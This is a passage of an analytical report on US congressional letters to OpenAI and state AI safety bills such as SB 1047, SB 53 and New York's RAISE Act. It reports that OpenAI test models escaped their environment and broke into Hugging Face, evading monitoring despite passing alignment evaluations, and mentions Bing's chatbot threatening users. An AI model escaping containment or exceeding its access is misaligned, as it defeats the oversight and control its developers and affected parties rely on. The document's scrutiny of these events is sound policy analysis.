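Comer and all ten attorneys general who wrote to the SEC are Republicans. Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* accused the party of choosing its targets, since Republicans had refused to look into a $500 million investment by United Arab Emirates officials in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The complaint about consistency is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the Helion proposal was proper.

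The suspicion that the inquiry serves Musk is based on timing and connections. Comer had supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. He wrote to Altman during the trial and repeated Musk's allegation that OpenAI had "abandoned its charitable goals". Musk also owns a competing AI company, which would benefit if OpenAI's share sale went badly.

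OpenAI's critics usually get too little credit for having concerns independent of Musk. Comer relied mainly on the Journal's reporting, which was available to him without Musk's help. Altman is also an ally of President Trump and gave $1 million to his inauguration fund. Democrats Warren and Trahan had asked about the same kind of conflict long before the trial. In California, the Democratic attorney general's office was worried enough about the charity to impose terms, but it declined to join Musk's lawsuit and then refused to reconsider, as MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reported.

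In April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI's Kwon also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

Comer's questions were legitimate, whatever his reasons for asking them, and the evidence that he was acting for Musk is circumstantial. His silence since then is harder to defend. He told Altman that the inquiry would inform legislation. He could address much of the suspicion by publishing whatever OpenAI sent him, or by issuing a subpoena if it sent nothing.

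## Letters to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Over the next three months, members of Congress sent Altman at least seven letters about the breach or its aftermath. Two of the senders, Blumenthal and Hawley, had run the 2024 hearing with OpenAI's former insiders, but none of the seven letters appears to mention the 2023 firing or the exit agreements.

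### Twenty-three questions and a late reply

The first letter came from Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released the letter, dated 31 July, on 3 August. Ogles and Ramirez were worried that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had apparently not noticed in real time. They asked for a briefing but set no deadline and listed no questions.

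A briefing lets committee staff ask follow-up questions, and a company may share information it would not make public. But the public learns what was said only if a participant discloses it. Neither OpenAI nor the subcommittee appears to have said whether this briefing took place.

On 10 August, Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, many of them in several parts, and requested written answers within two weeks. They asked when OpenAI had discovered the breach, when it could have stopped it, and how often its models had reached the open internet without permission. They also asked whether the company had followed its Preparedness Framework and whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of such an incident. They wanted OpenAI to publish its logs as well.

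That same day, Casar and Ramirez led a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). As members of the minority, they could not call hearings themselves. In *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting very good and productive, and spoken of a light-touch framework for AI. She saw no sign that he had changed his position since.

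OpenAI answered the 23 questions on 31 August, a week late. Much of its reply referred the lawmakers to a conference talk, a blog post, reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and a review of the breach by METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups.

In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" and listed nine matters it had left open. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier activity in May and June in a footnote, but had not described the incidents or said how many there were. It also had not said how it classified the models under its own framework, or whether it had told any government agency about the breach. Casar gave it until 15 September to answer in full.

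Most of his complaints were fair. Several of the open questions could be answered with a number, a date or a yes or no, and OpenAI could at least have said it did not know. His demand for guardrails that would "guarantee" no recurrence was less reasonable, since no company can honestly promise that. Releasing full logs might also help the next attacker, but OpenAI could still release an edited version.

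Rep. Greg Casar found Anthropic, a rival developer, about as evasive as OpenAI. He had written to Anthropic about its own security incidents, and he told the company it had failed to fully answer most of his questions. His responses to both companies are in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

### Blumenthal, Hawley and the outside review

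Two more letters followed on 9 September. Hawley wrote as chairman of the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management and announced an investigation. Blumenthal wrote separately, signing his letter alone and not invoking any committee. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* attributed both letters to members of the subcommittee, which makes them sound like a joint effort.

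Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI seven questions, with answers due on 24 September. He mainly wanted to know whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. He also asked why it had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after acknowledging that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors.

Blumenthal and Casar gave different accounts of the review. Casar wrote that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine events between 26 June and 13 July. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that they received data on only one week of the models' activity. Someone may have confused the time the investigators spent at OpenAI with the period they could study. The larger criticism holds either way, because the misconduct had begun in May and neither period would have included that month.

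Blumenthal ended by asking when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Of the questions published in 2026, this comes closest to the old complaint that the board could not oversee the chief executive. But Blumenthal described the committee as purely advisory, although by then it had the power to stop a launch. He could have asked whether it had considered holding back Astra. The answer would have shown how the strongest safeguard from OpenAI's restructuring worked when a launch was at stake.

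Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and a broad request for documents, both due on 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after researchers knew that agents (models acting on their own) were misbehaving. He also complained that it had "redacted many important details" from its report on the breach.

OpenAI's own account partly supports him. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* drew on the company's report of 26 August, which says staff saw an agent breaking the rules in late May but did not understand what it meant. Casar had noted that OpenAI's security systems also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that testing continued both times. "Careless" might be the better word for the May lapse alone, but three missed signals are harder to explain as a misunderstanding.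 Hawley had asked for internal messages, which would show who saw the alerts and who decided to continue.

On 10 September Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, also asked that federal cybersecurity agencies get immediate access to the information they need to judge the risks of OpenAI's models. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), the company answered his request and Hawley's with one press statement, which said it had carried out "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report. CyberScoop received the same statement for *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. The statement did not address Hawley's complaint about the redactions.

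The Next Web also reported that OpenAI had just asked Congress for national safety rules that would require developers to give written notice whenever a model got around security controls. Casar had asked for much the same information in August. OpenAI could have given Congress a count of its own incidents without a new law, though it may have wanted its competitors to be under the same duty before it disclosed more, which is an understandable commercial position.

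### The three fired researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety and alignment staff. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the breach. Korbak was METR's technical contact for it, according to the open letter all three published, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

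OpenAI reportedly fired the three safety researchers after checking their personal phones. Constantin reported that the company found they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, while they said it was punishing them for being outspoken about safety.

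The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies at OpenAI. They said they had followed the company's working norms at the time, and they denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. They also worried about the colleagues they had left behind, writing that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

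The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Both could be true, because such rules often cover how employees store or delete messages as well as what they reveal. Even if all three broke a rule of that kind, it would be fair to ask whether they should have been dismissed for it. The disappearing messages don't settle much, since many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they may have destroyed the best evidence of what the three told Greenblatt.

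On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman again. They expressed "concern over your decision to fire apparent whistleblowers at your company" and sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due on 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

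They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Constantin reported that on the same day OpenAI announced the results of a replay of the breach, in which its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. The monitors are a real improvement if they work as well on problems OpenAI hasn't already studied, but they don't affect whether staff can speak freely.

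The lawmakers were right to write "apparent", because it is not obvious that the three were whistleblowers in any legal sense. Their letter also acknowledged OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI's January 2026 policy lets staff go to outside authorities, but Redwood is a private research group, so that permission probably did not cover conversations with Greenblatt. However, OpenAI had brought Redwood in to review the breach, and some of its staff had to talk to outside investigators as part of their jobs. A company that does this needs to tell its employees exactly what they may share, and by the researchers' account, OpenAI had left that unclear.

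### The warnings missing from the August reply

The most serious charge in the October letter, for which the lawmakers cited the New York Times, was that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had mentioned none of this in its reply of 31 August.

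The company left this out even though the House Democrats had asked directly in August whether anyone had warned it. Casar does not seem to have noticed the gap at first. His 2 September list of nine open matters did not include the question about warnings, though he did not present the list as complete. He raised the question only once he could cite a newspaper report. A basic weakness of oversight by letter is that lawmakers can usually tell when a company has skipped a question but rarely know whether it had anything to hide.

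There may be an innocent explanation. The people who drafted the reply might not have known about the warnings. OpenAI might also have thought a general complaint about monitoring was too far removed from a break-in at another company to count as a warning of "such an incident". That would be a very generous interpretation, since a lack of monitoring is a large part of why OpenAI took so long to notice the break-in. The company could have explained itself in its answer to the October letter, but no answer appears to have become public by early December, three weeks after the deadline.

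The executives' reported reply also closely resembles Toner's and Saunders's complaint to the Senate about launch dates. The 2024 testimony and the Times report come from different people and concern different models, which makes it less likely that the problem was confined to one hurried release, though neither proves that it was company policy.

### No mention of the 2023 firing

The letters from Ogles and Ramirez, from Blumenthal, and from Casar in August and September do not mention Altman's removal or the exit agreements. Press accounts of Hawley's and Van Hollen's letters do not mention them either, and neither does Constantin's account of the October letter, although the treatment of safety staff was one of that letter's main subjects.

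The omission is most surprising in Blumenthal's case. He had heard Saunders testify about weak security at OpenAI, and quoting that testimony would have helped him argue that the company had been warned long before 2026. Testimony from the Musk trial about skipped safety reviews was also only four months old.

Part of the reason is probably that different people wrote the letters. None of the eight members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI in the summer of 2024 signed any of the letters of August and September 2026. Trahan, the only House member among the eight, did not join Casar's group. Lawmakers also had less use for the history, because after July 2026 they could point to a break-in that OpenAI had admitted. In 2024 they had to rely on contracts, resignations and press reports to argue that the company might be careless with dangerous technology.

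Almost none of the published questions require knowledge of the 2023 firing, which is fairly strong evidence that the governance crisis did not drive the later inquiries.

### Old questions and new ones

Some of the questions from 2024 did return, although the lawmakers did not present them as old ones.

| Subject | Asked in 2024 | Asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from staff | Had employees raised concerns about cybersecurity? | Had anyone warned of such an incident? |
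| Retaliation | Had anyone suffered for using the hotline? | Had OpenAI fired others for raising safety concerns? |
| Outside scrutiny | Could independent experts test models before release? | Had OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood? |
| The company's own rules | Which products had bypassed safety reviews? | How had OpenAI classified the models, and were the required safeguards in place? |
| Government access | Would US agencies get the next model early? | Would cybersecurity agencies get information on the models' risks? |

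Schatz and his colleagues asked a version of the question about warnings in 2024, and Casar and his colleagues asked another two years later. Neither group got a public answer. OpenAI could easily have answered "no" if that were true, so its repeated silence is mildly suspicious, though hardly proof.

Most of the questions published in the new letters were about what AI systems do when nobody is watching them closely. The older letters had been about a company's treatment of people and money, but none of the new published questions covered exit agreements, vested equity, access to share sales or the 20 percent promise. Casar's group asked, for instance, whether any model had tried to undermine OpenAI's control over future models, and whether the company would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself. Hawley asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue". Few members of Congress would have asked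 a company that in 2024, when the problem was still mostly hypothetical.

Concern for whistleblowers crossed party lines, as it had when Grassley wrote. Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach and demanded that no employee face "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities by the company, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The word "harmful" extended the demand to reports of dangers that broke no law. The attorneys general wrote while OpenAI's review was still under way, weeks before the company fired the three researchers.

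### Who got the fuller answers

The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI took more care with a committee chairman or a bipartisan pair than with members of the minority party writing on their own. The only detailed written reply made public went to Casar's group of Democrats, who had no power to compel one. OpenAI responded to the attorneys general's letter with a short statement to Fox News, promising to share its technical report with the attorneys general, according to Fox Business. Hawley had a chairman's authority, but the only public response to him is the one OpenAI gave to the press.

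The pattern was similar in 2024, when OpenAI's one substantial reply went to five senators who wrote in their own names. In both years, OpenAI gave its fullest answer to the first group that sent it a long list of written questions. This may be because a list is easier for a company to work through, or because ignoring one looks bad when many members have signed it, but two cases are too few to establish the reason.

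The comparison is also unfair to the committees in one respect, because either inquiry could have learned a great deal without the public knowing. Ogles and Ramirez asked for a private briefing, and any documents Hawley received would have gone to his staff. But neither inquiry has published anything that outsiders could check. Casar's office did post OpenAI's reply online, so his group could later show that the staff warnings were missing from it.

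## State debates on AI safety bills

Congress could question OpenAI about its safety work, but it had passed no law setting safety rules for the company's models. California, New York and Illinois have since passed such laws. California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. That bill was halfway through the legislature when OpenAI's exit agreements became public. California keeps every dated draft of a bill, so readers can check which clauses were there before the scandal.

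### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, less than three months after the 2023 firing. The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and a later draft narrowed this to models whose training computation also cost over $100 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol listing the tests it would run. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire outside auditors. The state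 attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

SB 1047's threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train any model that existed in mid-2024, so even if the bill had already been law, it would probably not have applied to GPT-4 in India or to the hurried launch of GPT-4o.

### A clause older than the scandal

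SB 1047 had a whistleblower clause by 20 March 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of what the bill does and who supports or opposes it, describes the clause in that day's draft. Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements in May, so they cannot have inspired the clause.

Under the clause, a developer could not stop an employee from giving the attorney general information, or retaliate for it, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the information showed the developer was breaking the new rules. Developers had to tell staff about these rights, and the attorney general could publish a complaint if that served the public interest. The clause protected only reports of violations, but the bill would also have created many new rules, and employees could have reported violations of those.

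Committee staff do not appear to have mentioned Altman's 2023 firing, although it had already happened. They mostly treated OpenAI as an example of good practice. They quoted Altman's 2023 Senate testimony at length, including the six months of work on GPT-4, to show that developers already claimed to take precautions like those in the bill. Less than five months after Sutskever voted to fire Altman, they also listed the two men one after the other among the signatories of a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

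### The insiders' letter reaches Sacramento

*SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing on 18 June, opens with three paragraphs from the insiders' open letter, published two weeks earlier. Committee staff dated the letter two days early and attributed it to current and former OpenAI employees, omitting the two signatories with ties to Google DeepMind. They used it to support the bill, writing that the letter highlighted companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks and that SB 1047 sought to strengthen those obligations.

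One of the quoted sentences is relevant to Altman's 2023 firing, though committee staff do not appear to have made the connection. The insiders wrote that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and said they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change this. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the best-known structure of that kind, and it had failed to make Altman's dismissal last.

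The crisis may also have changed the bill's whistleblower clause. Its terms were the same on 18 June as in March, but Wiener had promised to keep working on the bill and to expand its whistleblower protections. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four more amended drafts between 20 June and 22 August. By the end of that period, the bill also protected employees who warned the attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to two of the former OpenAI employees who had signed the open letter. They had asked for this kind of protection, which covered warnings about dangers as well as violations. The timing suggests that the insiders influenced the change, though Wiener might have widened the clause anyway.

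### What the bill's opponents said

A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that size is a poor measure of danger, since a small model can be harmful and a large one harmless. It also complained that an early draft of the bill seemed to require developers to rule out dangers before training a model, when they had nothing to test. Senate staff replied that the draft only asked developers to determine whether they could rule out those dangers. The Assembly committee, whose staff called this determination confusing, later removed it.

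Developers of open models had a different worry, because anyone can download and change their models, and the developers cannot recall the copies. The committee therefore limited the shutdown requirement to models and copies that the developer controls.

Other objections were weaker. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, opponents wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" nobody could misuse their models, but the June draft required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or even practical certainty. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the dangers the bill addressed as "speculative fiction", but Senate staff pointed out that industry leaders had described them in public.

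The early drafts were vague in places, and Senate staff admitted this about the definition of a covered model. The opponents whom committee staff quoted said a lot about testing, liability and open models, but little or nothing about whistleblowers.

### OpenAI opposes the bill

On 21 August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. Jason Kwon signed the letter, three weeks after he assured five US senators that OpenAI's staff could raise concerns without retaliation.

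Kwon supported the aim of developing powerful AI safely but argued that the federal government should write the rules. He wrote that the bill dealt with biological and nuclear weapons, which federal agencies know far more about than states do. In his view, states that built up their own expertise would compete with the federal government for a small number of specialists. Kwon thought states could usefully regulate narrower problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring. He also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California. He cited Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, two California Democrats in Congress who also opposed the bill.

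The point about weapons expertise is sound. A single national standard would also be simpler for everyone, but Congress had not passed one. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed: one to back the AI Safety Institute, one to give researchers access to computing power and one for AI education. These bills are a weak substitute for one that could have stopped a dangerous release.

He did not mention the whistleblower clause, and none of his arguments applies well to it. A state doesn't need expertise in nuclear weapons to stop a company from punishing an employee who calls the attorney general. He could have backed the clause while opposing the rest of the bill, and doing so would have put little burden on OpenAI if its new promises to staff were sincere.

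### The former employees answer

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly".

Of all the documents in these debates, the letter makes the fullest use of the OpenAI crisis to argue for a state bill. The two men cited the exit agreements, the Indian test, security lapses and the departures of safety researchers. They also noted that Bing's chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, had threatened users. They wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, a claim the company has denied. They did not mention that the board had fired Altman. All their evidence about OpenAI concerned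 how it treated its staff and its safety work.

They answered Kwon's main points in turn:

- The federal bills he preferred would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a dangerous product, and Congress was unlikely to pass anything stronger.
- Companies had already promised the White House most of what SB 1047 required. The bill would make them show that they were keeping those promises.
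- Leaving California would not help a company avoid the bill, because it covered anyone doing business there. OpenAI had also hinted that it might leave Europe over the EU's AI law, and it stayed.

The last reply is the strongest, but it does not fully answer Lofgren's objections. She had also warned that companies might stop releasing models in California, though few would willingly give up a market that large.

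Saunders and Kokotajlo were less fair about OpenAI's motives. They said its objections did not seem to be in good faith, though a company can sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. To show that Altman had changed his position, they quoted his promise to "aggressively support all regulation" from an email he sent in 2015, before OpenAI existed. They also cited better evidence, his 2023 request to the Senate for licences and safety tests. They contrasted OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes, got some of them, and then judged that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

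They also praised SB 1047 for protecting only disclosures to government officials, a limit they thought carefully balanced whistleblowing against companies' trade secrets. In June they had signed a letter asking for much more, including the freedom to raise concerns in public. By August they were evidently willing to settle for a confidential channel to the state. In September, Saunders told the US Senate that he also wanted an independent oversight organization and mandatory transparency.

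### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

His main objection resembled the industry's. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

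However, Newsom rejected some of the opponents' broader claims, including Kwon's central argument. He said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. None of the reasons he gave concerned the whistleblower clause or OpenAI's conduct.

Governor Gavin Newsom seems to have cared less about model size than his SB 1047 veto message implied. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and puts most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The more important change was that SB 53 does not let the state block a model's release.

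### SB 53 starts with the whistleblowers

When Wiener tried again in early 2025, he kept only the vetoed bill's public computing cluster for researchers and its protection for whistleblowers. No opponent wrote to the California Senate Judiciary Committee in time for its April hearing, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). The committee approved the bill 13 to 0, and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Lawmakers apparently found it easy to protect AI staff who report a possible catastrophe once the bill no longer required tests or banned risky releases.

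Newsom had asked a group of experts how to regulate the most capable models. After they reported in June, Wiener added disclosure rules to the bill. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The state would not set standards for what the framework had to contain.

After industry opposition returned, Wiener narrowed the bill again in early September, dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The changes were large enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to its privacy committee on 11 September. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair allowed each side two witnesses and each witness two minutes.

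### Who may report what

The September draft set several conditions for whistleblower protection, laid out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The bill protects only "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Saunders would probably have qualified, but a product engineer who noticed a skipped test probably would not. Wiener removed contractors from the bill's protections in September, so people hired to attack or audit a model are not covered. Toner and her fellow directors would not have qualified, since they were not employees.

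The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the bill's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out largely on its own, or a model that evades human control.

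The employee may report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Existing California law barred employers from adopting a "rule, regulation, or policy" that stopped staff from reporting violations of the law. *SB 53* adds the word "contract" and forbids developers from even entering into one that prevents a covered disclosure. The word was not in the April draft. Its addition is the closest either California bill comes to addressing OpenAI's exit agreements, though the public record does not show whether Wiener had them in mind.

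Under the April draft, an employee could sue for retaliation and seek a court order and legal fees. If she showed that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, the company had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees because companies rarely admit to retaliation. The enacted law appears to keep this approach.

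The protections changed considerably over the two bills:

| Draft | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom, outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Employees | Violations of the bill | The attorney general |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Employees | Violations; an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The attorney general or the Labor Commissioner |
| SB 53, April 2025 | Employees | A critical risk; false statements about managing one | The attorney general or federal authorities |
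| SB 53, September 2025 | Risk and safety staff only | A specific danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the bill | The attorney general or a federal authority |

SB 53 is better than the first clause of SB 1047 on what people may report, but it protects fewer people. It would also have met only some of the demands OpenAI's critics made in 2024. SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop a safety researcher from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but it does not prohibit contracts that stop her from telling a newspaper that OpenAI rushed its tests. OpenAI's exit agreements mostly suppressed public criticism.

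The Indian test is a harder case because the model posed no catastrophic risk, so a worried employee would have needed a violation to report. The experts Newsom consulted had described almost exactly this problem, giving the example of a company "releasing a model without following the protocol" in its own safety policy. SB 53 addresses it by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI had promised in its framework that the Deployment Safety Board would review every launch, skipping the review would be illegal, and a safety employee could report it. But OpenAI writes its own framework, and employees have very little to report if a company promises only "extensive testing."

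The April draft also included a provision that would have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. At least once a quarter, companies would have had to share staff reports and their responses with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report. A report accusing a chief executive would therefore have reached the directors without going through him. Neither of SB 53's two analyses describes the provision as a response to the 2023 firing.

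### How California's lawmakers described OpenAI in 2025

Neither analysis of SB 53 mentions the 2023 firing or the exit agreements. The bill's sponsors and their allies came closest to mentioning the agreements when they wrote to the Senate committee that "company contracts may prevent" AI researchers and engineers "from reporting concerns". They complained about broad non-disparagement agreements across the industry but did not mention that OpenAI had made such agreements well known.

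When they did name OpenAI, they used it as a good example. "Many companies already have internal processes, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and Microsoft," they wrote, to argue that the bill would only make an emerging practice compulsory. Assembly staff mentioned OpenAI's technology and quoted Altman's prediction that AI with human-level abilities could be "a few thousand days" away. Anthropic's letter of support listed OpenAI among the developers that already published safety frameworks.

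The sponsors were trying to persuade legislators that SB 53 was modest, and a list of OpenAI's failings would have made it look like a punishment for one company. The 2025 documents therefore contain much less about the crisis than the June 2024 analysis does, though the sponsors still relied on the insiders' argument about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

### The industry's case against special protection

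By September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations had objected to the whistleblower section. They argued that it rewrote the law for a single industry and that existing law works because it covers illegal acts, so everyone knows what counts. They added that researchers disagree about which experiments are risky and that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" is too open to interpretation.

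Their concern about clarity is reasonable, because nobody can say exactly when a danger becomes substantial, and a company could spend years in court over the question. But the bill sets a high threshold for a catastrophe and has a short list of recipients, so staff are unlikely to be able to use it to air ordinary disagreements.

The associations' claim that existing law already covered the problem was weaker. They cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting people who report dangers to public health or safety, but it protects employees who report fraud, mainly at publicly traded companies, and OpenAI was privately held. By emphasizing illegal acts, the associations also conceded the insiders' main point, that existing protections focus on illegal activity.

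The associations' argument about the bill's scope was better. The bill exempts companies with under $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, although a small company can build a dangerous model. Newsom's experts had warned against such thresholds, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The associations also asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before facing a fine, which seems fair for a late form but much less so for a hidden safety failure.

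### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

An early draft of New York's bill had broader whistleblower terms than California's. It protected contractors as well as employees and set a penalty of $10,000 per violation. In September 2025, California Assembly staff described those terms as part of the bill New York had passed, but their footnote links to an earlier draft, and the terms appear to have been removed before the final vote.

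That loss matters less because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and independent contractors. Giving everyone the same protection could also answer the complaint in California about a special rule for AI.

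It is unclear whether Bores, Gounardes or their colleagues cited OpenAI's troubles when they argued for New York's RAISE Act. There is little sign of the 2023 firing's influence in the act's terms, which cover safety plans and incident reports but not boards or executives' investments. The legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The version that takes effect in January 2027 sets the maximum at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

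Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had removed audits from SB 53. Toner had recommended audits to the Senate, but many people proposed them before and after her testimony, including supporters of SB 1047 in early 2024, so the Illinois law's contents do not show that OpenAI's crisis influenced it. There is also no clear public evidence that SB 315's supporters cited the crisis.

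### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned former AI company insiders about a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. All 51 members were invited, in a format the council had last used in 2022. In *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, Gioino (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified under subpoena, which is rare for the council. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who had resigned from Anthropic in September, came voluntarily.

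No congressional committee is known to have subpoenaed anyone over the OpenAI crisis. A subpoenaed witness is not necessarily reluctant, and Kokotajlo had been publicly criticising OpenAI for two years.

Kokotajlo said the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. He feared that companies across the industry would believe they had solved such problems when they had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". Coxon said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. He thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path.

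The Associated Press' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) called the witnesses "recently departed", which was true of Coxon and Turner, but Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier. He could describe the company as it was in early 2024, but he knew about the Hugging Face breach from public reports, as the council did.

Turner's account of Google was the most detailed description of how a company makes decisions. He had tried to stop a Pentagon contract that, he said, placed no limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, "who never finished evaluating it", Turner said, and Google signed the contract in the meantime. His account resembles Toner's complaint about fragile internal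 safeguards, though Google's structure is very different from OpenAI's.

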